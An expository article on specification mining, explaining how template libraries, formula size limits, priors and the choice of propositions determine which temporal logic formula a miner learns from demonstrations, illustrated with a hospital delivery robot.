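# How restrictions on formulas and preferences for simple ones shape the temporal logic specifications learned from demonstrations

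## What a specification miner does, and why the data do not settle the formula

A formal specification is a requirement on a system's behaviour, written in a logic so that a program can check whether the behaviour meets it. Engineers use specifications to verify designs and monitor running systems, and some robot planners take them as goals. Writing them by hand is tedious and error-prone. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, survey a decade of attempts to generate them automatically through specification mining. A miner is a program that takes recordings of behaviour, usually good and sometimes bad, and returns a formula consistent with them.

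From then on, the formula stands in for what the person wanted. A planner using it may do anything it permits, and a monitor raises an alarm at anything it forbids. The choice of formula therefore matters, because a great many formulas fit a finite set of recordings, and they differ in which unrecorded behaviour they permit. Which one the miner returns depends on its designers' decisions about which formulas it can return and which it ranks first.

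### Traces and temporal logic

A miner takes traces as input. A trace is a finite sequence of time steps, each listing the propositions that are true at that step. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact that someone chose to record. For example, {scan}; ∅; {deliver} is a three-step trace in which scan is true at the first step, no proposition is true at the second, and deliver is true at the third. A demonstration is a trace that someone produced by carrying out the task. Miners treat it as acceptable unless it is labeled unacceptable.

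The usual language for the answer is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its original version describes infinite traces, which suits programs that never stop. Demonstrations do stop, and for them there is a finite-trace version, LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out in detail. Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), plus four temporal operators:

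- X φ (next): there is a next step, and φ holds there.
- F φ (eventually): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ (always): φ holds now and at every later step to the end of the trace.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at the trace's first step. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to hold eventually, but φ may be false at the step where ψ first holds.

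The end of the trace causes some surprises. At the last step X φ is false whatever φ is, so the formula ¬X true holds at the last step and nowhere else. And G F φ, which over infinite traces means that φ keeps happening forever, shrinks over finite traces to the claim that φ holds at the last step. (F G φ shrinks to the same claim.)

Miners also need a measure of how complicated a formula is. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use two. The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, counting a negated proposition as one node. Its temporal depth is the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another. Their example, G(p → F ¬q), has size 5 (its nodes are G, →, p, F and ¬q) and temporal depth 2.

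Other papers measure formula size differently, which matters when comparing their size limits. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) counts distinct subformulas, so a repeated subformula counts once. The formula (p U G q) ∨ X(G q) therefore has size six, although its syntax tree has eight nodes. A size limit of seven would allow this formula if size means distinct subformulas, but exclude it if size means tree nodes.

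### A hospital robot

Take a robot that carries medicine to patients. Its log has three propositions: deliver (the robot hands over the medicine at this step), scan (it scans the patient's wristband) and wet (it is on a wet patch of floor). The hospital wants the medicine delivered, wants the robot to stay off wet floor, and wants no delivery before a scan. In LTLf:

F deliver ∧ G ¬wet ∧ (¬deliver U scan)

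As written, this formula has size 9. F deliver contributes two nodes, G ¬wet two, ¬deliver U scan three, and the two ∧ signs one each. Its temporal depth is 1 because no temporal operator sits inside another.

Nobody at the hospital writes LTLf, so the staff steer the robot through the task and give the miner three demonstrations:

- {scan}; ∅; {deliver}
- ∅; {scan}; {deliver}
- {scan}; ∅; ∅; {deliver}

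All of them satisfy the intended rule. So what else do they satisfy?

At one extreme there is the formula "true", which every trace satisfies. Neider and Roy observe that this is the smallest formula consistent with any set of positive examples, and that it is useless. (If the miner's grammar has no constant for it, scan ∨ ¬scan does the same job.)

At the other extreme is a formula that lists the demonstrations exactly. For the first one it reads:

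scan ∧ ¬deliver ∧ ¬wet ∧ X(¬scan ∧ ¬deliver ∧ ¬wet ∧ X(¬scan ∧ deliver ∧ ¬wet ∧ ¬X true))

Each X moves one step forward, each group of three literals fixes the value of every proposition at that step, and the final ¬X true means the trace must end there. Only the first demonstration satisfies this formula. Writing a similar formula for each of the other two demonstrations and joining all three with ∨ gives a 78-node formula that only the three demonstrations satisfy.

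Every fitting formula lies between these two. If a formula accepts all three demonstrations, the list implies it, because the list accepts only those traces. Conversely, any formula the list implies accepts all three demonstrations. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the general version in its section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*. A miner's hypothesis space is the set of formulas it can return, and its version space is the subset that agrees with every label seen so far. The most general and most specific members of the version space determine the rest. Positive examples can make the most specific members more general, but "true" always remains the most general member.

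Here are five formulas that fit the three demonstrations, with their answers on traces that the miner has not seen.

| Formula | Size | {scan}; {wet}; {deliver} | {scan}; {deliver}; ∅ | {deliver} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| G(¬wet ∧ F deliver) | 5 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| F deliver ∧ (¬deliver U scan) | 6 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| the intended rule | 9 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
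| the list of demonstrations | 78 | rejects | rejects | rejects |

### Dropped and spurious constraints

The formula of size 6 lets the robot roll through a puddle on its way to the patient. It has a dropped constraint, which is a requirement that the person has but the learned formula does not enforce. If φ* is the intended rule and φ the learned one, a dropped constraint is a requirement that φ* implies and φ does not. Here, the dropped constraint is G ¬wet.

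Conversely, a spurious constraint is a requirement that φ implies and φ* does not. For example, G(¬wet ∧ F deliver) requires the trace to end on a delivery, because F deliver must hold at every step, including the last. The formula therefore rejects any trace in which the robot hands over the medicine and then moves away. Nobody at the hospital wants this rule, which arises because all three recordings happened to stop at the handover. The same formula also omits the scan requirement, so a single learned formula can both miss a real requirement and add a spurious one.

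A miner can't detect a dropped constraint from the training data. Every demonstration avoids the wet floor, so a formula that requires this and a formula that doesn't will both accept every demonstration, and no measure of fit can separate them. More demonstrations don't help, because an acceptable trace meets all of the person's requirements and so satisfies any formula that merely leaves some of them out. Even if the hospital recorded ten thousand flawless runs, the formula of size 6 would accept them all.

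Spurious constraints fit the training data as well as genuine ones do, but one more good run can rule them out. If the robot delivers and then takes a step back towards its dock while the recorder is still running, the trace {scan}; {deliver}; ∅ contradicts the supposed rule that every run ends with a delivery. Such a run will never be recorded if the demonstrators always switch the recorder off at the handover.

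All of this assumes that the log is correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) drops that assumption. It groups each recorded trace with the traces that differ from it in at most a fixed number of entries, and requires only that the formula accept at least one trace in each group. For a positive example, this requirement is weaker than accepting the recorded trace itself, so the set of fitting formulas can grow but not shrink.

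### Why some bias is unavoidable

Labeling some bad traces as well rules out the formula "true" and can restore a dropped constraint, but it still doesn't determine a single formula.

It is easy to construct a formula that agrees with every label in a sample. Neider and Gavran do this mechanically by using a chain of X operators to describe the first step at which each pair of a good and a bad trace differs, then combining the descriptions with ∧ and ∨. They dismiss the result as overfitting because it records differences between particular traces and captures no pattern.

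Even a carefully chosen finite sample cannot always single out the right formula. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) examines when a finite set of labelled examples can exclude every formula that is not equivalent to the target. For finite traces, it covers every choice of operators from a standard list, and the results are mostly negative. If a fragment of the logic contains U, or contains all the Boolean connectives and at least one temporal operator, then at least one of its formulas has no such set of examples.

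One of their examples also applies to the robot. If the longest labelled trace has 50 steps, we can add the clause "∨ X…X wet", with 50 X's, to the intended rule. No trace in the sample has a 51st step, so the clause is false on all of them and the new formula agrees with every label. But the formula also accepts any trace in which the robot is on wet floor at step 51, even if that trace breaks the intended rule. If the sample had longer traces, the same construction would work with more X's.

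The general argument is older than specification mining. Tom Mitchell made it in a 1980 Rutgers technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) restated the conclusion in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, writing that without bias, a learner classifies unobserved cases no better than random guessing. They use "bias" to mean anything, other than the labels, that influences what the learner concludes from the examples.

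Counting shows this for the robot. Three propositions allow 8 different steps, so there are 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,680 non-empty traces of at most four steps. LTLf can pick out any set of these traces, because a formula can list the members. The three demonstrations label three traces, which leaves 2^4677 different sets that fit. Each fitting set that contains the unlabelled trace {scan}; {wet}; {deliver} has a counterpart that differs only in leaving it out. The counterpart also fits, so exactly half of the fitting sets accept this run through the puddle. Exactly half also accept {scan}; {deliver}, which is a good run. Labelling a thousand more traces would reduce the number of fitting sets, but exactly half of those left would accept any given trace that is still unlabelled.

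LTLf cannot express every conceivable rule. De Giacomo and Vardi point out, for example, that no LTLf formula expresses "the trace has even length". Choosing the logic therefore excludes some answers, but it does not rule out any way of classifying a finite collection of traces. The miner needs something stronger to generalize to runs outside that collection.

### Restrictions and preferences

Designers can narrow the choice of formula in two ways. A restriction, such as a fixed template, a maximum size or a short list of permitted operators, removes formulas from the hypothesis space, so the miner cannot return them whatever the data are. A preference, such as one for the smallest formula that fits, leaves the other formulas available but ranks them lower. Many miners use both. For example, *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) imposes a size limit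 and then, among the formulas within it, looks for one that accepts a minimal set of traces.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a formula φ after seeing the data is proportional to P(data | φ) × P(φ). A preference gives a disfavoured formula a small but nonzero prior P(φ), which enough evidence can outweigh. A restriction sets P(φ) to zero for the formulas it excludes, so their probability stays zero whatever the data.

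Restricting the permitted hypotheses can let a learner generalise from a few examples. In the textbook's example, a learner predicts which articles a person reads from four yes-or-no features, and the only permitted hypotheses are conjunctions such as "crime and not local". After five labelled articles, out of 16 possible combinations of features, only "crime" and "crime and not local" fit the labels. These two hypotheses disagree only on local crime stories, so the learner can predict the person's choice on everything else. For instance, it predicts that the person skips an article about music that has nothing to do with crime, although it has never seen one. That prediction depends on the restriction to conjunctions. If the person does read the article, no permitted hypothesis fits.

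The same thing can happen to the robot's specification. Suppose the hospital adds three rejected traces, each chosen to break exactly one part of the intended rule: one that never delivers ({scan}), one that scans too late ({deliver}; {scan}), and one that has a wet step ({scan}; {wet}; {deliver}). G(¬wet ∧ F deliver) still agrees with all six labels. It has 5 nodes and the intended rule has 9, so a miner that prefers short formulas ranks it above the intended rule.

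If the miner only prefers short formulas, more labels can correct its choice. The hospital can eliminate the wrong formula by accepting the trace {scan}; {deliver}; ∅ or by rejecting {deliver}. There are finitely many formulas of up to nine nodes over three propositions, and each one that differs in meaning from the intended rule disagrees with it on some trace. A finite number of well-chosen labels is therefore enough to rank the intended rule, or an equivalent formula, first.

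If the miner can return only formulas of up to six nodes, no labels will lead it to the intended rule. Any equivalent formula has to mention deliver at least twice, because adding a delivery can make one trace satisfy the rule and another violate it. It also has to mention scan and wet. Joining these four leaves takes three two-place operators, so the formula needs at least seven nodes. Utgoff and Mitchell make the general point that a concept the language cannot describe is impossible to learn.

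Lecture notes by Riddle (1999) describe preference as the more desirable kind of bias, and the robot example suggests why. But restrictions have advantages that preferences lack. A limit on size makes the hypothesis space finite and excludes the 50-step loophole. With such a limit, Roy and Huang can prove that their learner identifies the target after a bounded number of labels, provided the target is in the space it searches.

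Data with labels of both kinds can sometimes show that this condition fails. Enough labelled traces will eventually contradict every formula of up to six nodes, leaving the miner with nothing to return. Utgoff and Mitchell treat that outcome as proof that the language is wrong, provided that the labels are right (a single mislabelled trace can also empty the version space). With demonstrations alone, the outcome never occurs in a space that contains "true" or an equivalent formula, because every demonstration satisfies that formula. The miner then always has a formula to return, whether or not the space contains the intended rule.

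Preferences have a similar limit when the only data are demonstrations. A miner that ranks formulas purely by shortness returns "true" whether it is given three good runs or three million. To return a different formula, it needs a rejected trace or a different preference.

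## Template libraries and the choice of propositions

The most direct way to restrict a miner is to give it a short list of templates, which are formulas with blanks for propositions. The miner fills the blanks in every possible way, tests each resulting formula on the traces, and uses ∧ to join the ones that pass.

Suppose the hospital robot's miner has three shapes: G ¬a (a never happens), F a (a happens at some point) and ¬a U b (b happens, and a does not happen before it). With three propositions, the first two shapes have three instances each, and the third has six if a and b must differ. Six of these twelve formulas hold on all three demonstrations: G ¬wet, F deliver, F scan, ¬deliver U scan, ¬wet U scan and ¬wet U deliver. Three of the six are redundant (F scan, for instance, follows from ¬deliver U scan). The other three give F deliver ∧ G ¬wet ∧ (¬deliver U scan), so the miner finds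 the intended rule from three good runs and no rejected traces.

This success depends partly on joining every formula that passes, which amounts to preferring the most restrictive formula the shapes allow. A miner that returned only the shortest formula that fits would produce something like F scan. The success also depends on which shapes are missing from the list. If the designer adds G F a, then G F deliver passes on all three demonstrations, and the joined formula gains the spurious rule that every run must end with a delivery.

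### Where the shapes come from

In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) investigated which requirements people write. Their earlier catalogue of patterns, proposed for engineers who use verification tools, includes absence (P never happens), universality (P always holds), existence (P happens), precedence (P happens only after Q has) and response (Q follows every P). It also has patterns for counting occurrences and for longer sequences. Each pattern applies within a scope, either the whole run or a part marked off by events. For example, "no delivery between a pickup and the next scan" is an absence with a limited scope.

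The catalogue was tested on 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering fields from hardware protocols to avionics and databases. Each specification was compared with the patterns by hand, and 511 of them, or 92%, matched. The response, universality and absence patterns made up about 80% of the sample.

The 92% is somewhat generous. It includes 49 specifications that fit only after the researchers recognised two new variants of the response pattern; without those, the share is 83%. It also includes some of the roughly ten specifications that were plainly wrong as written, because the researchers could tell what the writer had meant. The paper gives only a count of the 44 specifications that did not match, so readers cannot tell what kinds the catalogue misses. The researchers, their students and their collaborators wrote more of these 44 than outsiders did, but all 139 specifications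 they wrote after the catalogue existed matched it. Perhaps the catalogue suited their needs, or perhaps having it at hand led them to write specifications that fit it.

A miner's library must also have a template for every requirement of a task, and most tasks have several requirements. If each of five requirements had an independent 92% chance of matching a template, all five would match about 66% of the time.

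Some miners let the user supply the formula's shape as a template. *General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015) presents Texada, a tool that takes a template and a software log and returns the instances that hold on the log. From a record of login attempts and the template G(x → X F y), it produces G(guest login → X F authorized), meaning that authorization eventually follows every guest login. *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner* (Lemieux and Beschastnikh) describes the tool as an aid for investigating programs. An accidental rule does less harm in that use, where an engineer loses some time reading it, than in robot planning, where the planner would obey it.

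How Texada handles propositions also affects which rules it can find. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) reports that Texada treats each combination of true propositions as a separate symbol. The robot's three propositions therefore give eight symbols, four of which include wet. Ruling out the symbol {wet} would still allow {scan, wet}, so keeping the robot off wet floor takes four rules instead of one.

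### Templates with numbers in the blanks

Engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL) for machines that produce continuous measurements. STL extends LTL with conditions on real numbers and time limits on the operators. The blanks in an STL template can be thresholds and times, as in "speed falls below v within t seconds". *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "validity domain" for the set of values for which a recording satisfies the template.

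Finding the whole validity domain exactly can be very slow, because the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the formula. In many templates, however, raising a number can only make the formula easier to satisfy. If the formula holds at one value, it also holds at every larger value, and if it fails at one value, it also fails at every smaller value. The miner can therefore test a few points and infer the results for large regions around them.

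A learner given a template still has to pick a value for each blank. If the template is "deliver within the first p steps" and the robot's demonstrations deliver at steps 3, 3 and 4, every p from 4 upwards fits. If the hospital's real limit is five steps, p = 4 wrongly rules out deliveries at step 5, and p = 100 allows deliveries that are far too late. Bartocci and colleagues recommend values on the boundary of the validity domain, the set of values that fit the demonstrations, to avoid overgeneralising from good examples. Here that value is 4. With two blanks, the boundary usually has many points. For example, a robot whose speed drops below 1 metre per second after 2 seconds and below 0.5 after 4 seconds satisfies two tight versions of the same template, and neither implies the other.

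A formula shape that carries over to a new setting may still need different numbers. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) mined STL formulas from the step-by-step confidence of language models, starting from base shapes such as "confidence stays above μ from step a to step b". The shapes that marked wrong answers overlapped heavily across types of task. But when they kept one shape and fitted its numbers to individual questions, the thresholds varied widely, although the time bounds were fairly stable.

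### A template for tasks with an order

Shah and colleagues built a template for tasks made up of subtasks, such as laying a table. The learned formula always has three parts:

φ = φ_global ∧ φ_eventual ∧ φ_order

- φ_global = ⋀ G t, for every t in a set τ. These propositions must hold at every step.
- φ_eventual = ⋀ (π_w → F ω_w), for every subtask w in a set W₁. Here ω_w means that subtask w is complete, and π_w is the condition under which w applies.
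- φ_order = ⋀ (π_v → (¬ω_w U ω_v)), for every pair (v, w) in a set W₂. If v applies, w must not be complete before v is.

The user supplies the propositions, the candidates for τ and the list of subtasks, and the miner chooses the sets τ, W₁ and W₂. If dry means "not on wet floor" and every π is true, the robot's rule has τ = {dry}, W₁ = {deliver} and W₂ = {(scan, deliver)}. With dry as the only global candidate and scan and deliver as the subtasks, there are 24 combinations to consider, from two choices for τ, four for W₁ and three for W₂ (scan first, deliver first, or no order).

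The miner is Bayesian, so it also needs a prior over the possible orders. Shah and colleagues give three ways to sample one:

- **Linear chain.** Pick a random permutation of all the subtasks. Every subtask has a fixed place in a single sequence.
- **Sets of linear chains.** Pick a random permutation and cut it into pieces, starting a new piece after each subtask with probability 0.3. Order matters within a piece but not between pieces.
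- **Forest.** Insert the subtasks one at a time in random order. Each either starts a new tree or joins an existing one, with larger trees more likely to attract it, and then faces the same choice among the branches below the root. A subtask must come before everything beneath it in its tree, but siblings can come in any order.

In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, an agent had to visit points 1, 3 and 5 in that order, and points 2 and 4 at any time. No linear chain can express this rule, because a chain over five points fixes the order of all ten pairs and the rule fixes only three. Every chain therefore adds at least seven spurious constraints, and no chain fits two demonstrations that visit the points in different orders. For this reason, they left the linear-chain prior out of this test. With it, the model would still have returned a formula, because it gives a demonstration that breaks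 the formula a small likelihood instead of zero.

The other two priors can express that order, but they also exclude some orders that the template allows. Suppose the robot must collect the medicine and scan the wristband, in either order, before it delivers. The template's equations allow W₂ to contain both (collect, deliver) and (scan, deliver). In a forest, though, each subtask has at most one parent, so two subtasks with no order between them can't both come before a third. Three subtasks have 19 partial orders. Linear chains cover 6 of them, sets of chains cover 13 and forests cover 16. The three that forests miss are the orders of this kind.

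The outcome depends on the prior. If the staff demonstrate collecting and scanning in both orders, a strict miner limited to linear chains finds no formula that fits, and somebody will notice. A miner limited to forests, which are a richer hypothesis space, easily finds one, but it can do so by keeping "collect before deliver" and dropping "scan before deliver". The robot is then free to hand over the medicine before scanning the wristband, and no failed search alerts the staff to the missing constraint.

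### What the restriction buys

The strongest argument for templates is that they let a miner learn from very few demonstrations, as the twelve-instance miner did. Shah and colleagues make the same argument for restricting task orders when the user knows something about the task.

Templates also save time. The inference of Shah and colleagues took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. They compared it with TempLogIn, a tool that searches through combinations of STL clauses. With three clauses, TempLogIn took 33 minutes, and its formulas captured none of the intended behaviours. With five or ten clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours. The comparison favours the template somewhat, because TempLogIn also had to work out the propositions, which Shah and colleagues supplied by hand. But the difficulty is not limited to TempLogIn. Bartocci and colleagues note that searching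 freely for STL formulas with U is hard enough to need special methods such as genetic algorithms, whereas a template can include U without added difficulty.

There is less evidence for the claim that templates make specifications more readable. A conjunction of familiar clauses is easier to check than arbitrarily nested operators, and *Events in Property Patterns* describes the patterns as enabling non-experts to read and write specifications. Dwyer and colleagues believed that patterns would make specifications faster to write and more often correct, but acknowledged that they had only anecdotes from teaching to support this. Even when a formula is readable, a person checking it has to notice for themselves if a clause is missing.

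### Requirements that do not fit the template

A template can leave out many common specifications. The clauses of Shah and colleagues resemble four of the patterns (universality, absence, existence and precedence) applied to the whole run. These four account for 188 of the 555 specifications in the 1999 survey, about a third. The template has no clause for response, which accounts for 245. The survey covered requirements for hardware and software, so the proportions may differ for robot tasks, but "whenever this happens, do that" is an ordinary request.

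The condition π_w sits outside the temporal operators, so only its value at the first step of the trace matters. Suppose that dry is the only candidate for τ, that pickup, scan and deliver are the subtasks, and that every π is true. Whether a trace satisfies a formula in the template then depends only on whether the robot ever touches wet floor, which subtasks it completes, and the order in which it first completes them.

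The table shows three requirements for which this is not enough. The third column is for a miner that keeps every clause the good runs satisfy.

| Requirement | In LTLf | What the miner returns from good runs | A bad run it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan again after every pickup | G(pickup → X F scan) | The robot picks up, scans and delivers, with the first of each in that order | {pickup}; {scan}; {pickup}; {deliver} |
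| Deliver within five steps | deliver ∨ X(deliver ∨ X(…)), with four X's | F deliver, with no deadline | {pickup}; {scan}; ∅; ∅; ∅; {deliver} |
| Never touch wet floor unless an alarm is sounding | G(wet → alarm) | G dry, until a good run crosses wet floor during an alarm; after that, nothing about wet floor | {pickup}; {scan}; {wet}; {deliver} |

For the scanning rule and the deadline, the miner returns a weaker formula without warning. For the alarm rule, the formula can be too strong or too weak, depending on the demonstrations. If nobody demonstrates an alarm, the miner returns G dry, which is too strong because it prevents the robot from crossing a puddle even in an emergency. Once somebody demonstrates a correct emergency crossing, G dry no longer fits and the miner drops it, so the robot may cross wet floor at any time.

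Labelled bad runs reveal the problem. Suppose the sample contains the good run {pickup}; {scan}; {pickup}; {scan}; {deliver} and the first bad run in the table, labelled as unacceptable. Both runs stay dry, complete the same subtasks and first complete them in the same order, so no formula in the template separates them, and a strict miner returns nothing. The same happens with the deadline if the sample contains an on-time delivery and a late one, and with the alarm if it contains one crossing of each kind.

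An engineer can easily make the template cover the alarm rule by defining a new proposition, "dry or alarm sounding", and adding it to the candidates for τ. The template's shapes don't need to change.

### The proposition list is a restriction too

Each extra proposition gives a template miner more formulas to test. With k propositions, the three shapes from the start of this section have k² + k instances, so 3 propositions give 12 formulas and 20 give 420. Suppose the robot's log also recorded whether it used the lift, and that none of the three demonstrations did. G ¬lift would pass, and the robot would never use a lift. The demonstrations support this rule exactly as well as they support G ¬wet, because neither event happened in the three runs, and only the person who chose the propositions knows that "wet" marks a hazard and "lift" a convenience.

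Leaving out a proposition can prevent the miner from learning a requirement. If the log doesn't record whether the floor is wet, a run through a puddle and a run around it produce the same trace, so no formula can distinguish them. With demonstrations alone, the miner misses the requirement to avoid puddles, and nothing in the data reveals the omission. With labeled runs, the same trace can appear as both acceptable and unacceptable, which at least shows that something is missing.

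Shah and colleagues assume that the user has supplied every proposition the task needs. In one application, evaluating simulated air-combat exercises, experts helped choose the propositions, which include friendly losses reaching 25%, 50% and 75%. If a commander cared about a 10% limit, the learned formula could not express it, however many exercises the miner was given.

The choice of logic can hide information in the same way. Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026), in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, describe two logs of a task scheduler that list the same four events in the same order. The first job finishes after 3.5 time units in the good log, but takes 12.5 in the bad one and misses its deadline. LTL does not represent the delays between events, so no LTL formula over those events distinguishes the two logs.

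Ho and colleagues create new propositions to capture timing. Their program looks for a good trace and a bad trace that match once the delays are removed. It then finds two positions where the time elapsed between them is below some whole number in one trace and above it in the other. It uses that number to build a timed condition, such as "p happened within the last 4 time units", and adds the condition to the log as an ordinary true-or-false entry. Once every good trace differs from every bad one even without the delays, an ordinary LTL miner can find a formula that separates them. Ho and colleagues prove that their method finds a separating formula whenever a timed automaton (a finite-state machine with clocks) could separate the traces. But the method needs bad traces to compare with good ones, so it creates no timed conditions when given only demonstrations.

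*Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) starts from logs of data values instead of true-or-false entries. It uses a finite-trace version of Temporal Stream Logic, whose formulas can compare variables and describe how they change. The program first searches for functions that explain each change, such as "add 1 to the player's coordinate". It then rewrites the log in terms of those functions and comparisons and mines it much as an LTLf miner would.

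The researchers illustrate the method with FrozenLake, a grid game in which a player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. From two winning and two losing games, the miner correctly learned that the player must eventually reach the goal. It also learned that the player must never move up. This happened to separate the wins from the losses, but a controller built from it moved the player down into a hole. After the researchers added that loss to the sample, the miner learned to avoid two of the three holes. The next controller moved the player into the third, and with that loss added the miner found the correct rule. Because the rule compares the player's position with the holes' positions, it also works on boards with a different layout.

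A richer vocabulary allows rules that generalise better, but it also gives the miner more coincidental patterns to pick up. "Never move up" was available as a rule only because the program had identified which moves went up, and the miner could learn about holes only because the log recorded their locations.

### Restrictions that the user writes or explains

A fixed library applies the same restrictions to every task. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, instead let the user write restrictions for each task. Their tool, ATLAS, takes labelled traces and logical conditions on the formula's syntax tree, such as "the formula must mention region R". The user can also set an objective, such as making the formula as small as possible. A solver then looks for a formula that fits the traces, meets the conditions and does best on the objective.

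The main example for the miner ATLAS is an algorithm that should keep two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. Given a single good run, a miner without templates may return the bare proposition that process 0 is at its first instruction. Every run starts there, so more runs may not help. Asking for a formula of the shape G φ isn't enough either, because the miner can put a temporal operator inside φ and return "process 0 keeps coming back to its first instruction". The analyst therefore asks for a formula G φ in which φ has no temporal operators and uses the propositions cs₀ and cs₁ as much as possible. These mean that process 0 and process 1, respectively, are in the critical section, the code that uses the resource. ATLAS returns G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which means that the two processes are never in the critical section at the same time.

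That is the right rule, but the analyst supplied much of it. The analyst already knew that it was an invariant and which two propositions it concerned, and the miner found how the two relate. Zhang and colleagues say that their main users are expert specifiers and tool builders, who may well know such things. The hospital staff who steered the robot probably could not write conditions on syntax trees, but they could explain in a sentence what they wanted.

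*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) presents Janaka, a tool that starts from such a sentence. Janaka gives the explanation and the traces to a language model, which proposes several formulas, and then scores how well each formula fits the traces. If none scores well enough, Janaka splits these formulas into pieces, uses the pieces as templates, and runs a constraint solver to look for a better combination. The language model thus produces a small template library for one task.

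In their worked example, a designer explains that a user who logs in stays logged in until they log out or their session expires. Here p means that the user logs in, q that they keep using the app, r that the session expires and s that they log out. GPT-4 proposed F(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))), which has useful pieces but the wrong outer operator. The rule should apply to every login, so F should be G. Janaka returned G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s))).

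The outer operator is now right, but the second G adds a constraint the designer didn't ask for. It requires q U (r ∨ s) to hold at every step after a login, including the steps after the user has logged out. Over finite traces, the formula therefore rejects {p, q}; {s}; ∅, in which somebody logs in, logs out and then does nothing, although the designer's sentence allows this. Gupta and colleagues judge the new formula a better fit to both the explanation and the logs, and it probably does fit them better than GPT-4's proposal.

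Janaka reportedly produced better formulas than GPT-4 alone in 12 of 17 case studies. Giving GPT-4 the traces as well as the explanation improved its answers in 10 cases and made no difference in 3. A newer language model might make better first proposals, but checking them against good runs would still not expose a missing clause.

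## Limits on formula size, nesting depth and operators

A miner can also build formulas freely from the propositions and operators, without templates, but it then needs some other limit. Otherwise it can build infinitely many formulas, and as long as the labels don't contradict each other, one always fits, even if only by memorising the traces. Designers usually limit the formula's size, its temporal depth or the operators it may contain. Each of these limits excludes particular requirements, even though none is defined in terms of deliveries or wet floors.

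### How fast the number of formulas grows

Roy and Huang's miner starts with the propositions and their negations and builds larger formulas from smaller ones. It stores the smaller formulas even if they don't fit the traces, because the larger ones need them as parts. The table shows how many formulas it generated for targets over three propositions. The depth limit was 2 for all but two of the targets.

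| Target size | Size limit | Formulas generated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 200 | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.01 s |
| 5 | 6 | 56,000 | 0.1 s |
| 6 | 7 | 536,000 | 1.1 s |
| 7 | 8 | 3.9 million | 7.9 s |
| 7 | 9 | 31.4 million | 70 s |

The last row comes from a single run, which needed 3.4 GB of memory. The other rows are averages. The hospital robot's rule has nine nodes, so a miner can find it only with the limit in the last row.

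The miner had already discarded many formulas, including those nested too deeply and obvious duplicates such as F F φ, which means the same as F φ. Without these cuts, three propositions and the miner's seven operators would give about 161,000 formulas of up to six nodes and 192 million of up to nine. Twenty propositions would give 35 million formulas of up to six nodes. A log with more propositions therefore limits the miner to shorter formulas.

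### What the hardness results mean

A cleverer search may not avoid this growth. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem of deciding, given good traces, bad traces and a number k, whether some formula of at most k nodes accepts all the good traces and rejects all the bad ones. It covers every selection of operators from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, without negation. The problem is NP-complete if the selection contains X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨. A proposed formula is then quick to check, but no method can find one quickly on every input unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The robot's rule needs one of these pairs, F with ∧, because it joins F deliver to other clauses with ∧.

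One of their proofs explains the difficulty using a standard NP-complete problem, finding the smallest committee that includes a speaker of every language an office's customers use. Each language becomes a good trace whose i-th step shows person i if they speak the language and a blank otherwise, and the single bad trace contains only blanks. A formula such as F(ana ∨ ben ∨ eva) separates the traces exactly when those three people cover every language, and a committee of k people gives a formula of 2k nodes. A miner that always found the smallest formula quickly would therefore also solve the committee problem quickly. This proof needs a separate symbol for each person, but the results for the four hard pairs hold with only two or three symbols.

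Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, extended the hardness result to U and other two-place operators, using infinite traces that eventually repeat. They also found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time with very little memory if the number of two-place operators is fixed in advance. The robot's rule needs only three such operators, two ∧ signs and one U.

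NP-completeness is less of an obstacle for a miner with a small size limit. Mascle and colleagues show that with a limit of k nodes, even a naive search takes time at most proportional to (4s + 20)^k × n × ℓ, for s symbols, n traces of each kind and traces of length ℓ. With three symbols, each extra node multiplies this bound by 32, but doubling the number of traces only doubles it, so large samples are practical when formulas are short. The hardness results concern only the time needed to find a short formula that fits. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't show whether that formula is the one the person had in mind.

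### What a size limit removes

Five nodes are enough to express two of the robot rule's clauses, F deliver and G ¬wet. Six are enough for any two clauses, but all three take nine. With a limit of five or six nodes, the miner has to drop at least one clause, and the labels can only affect which clauses it drops.

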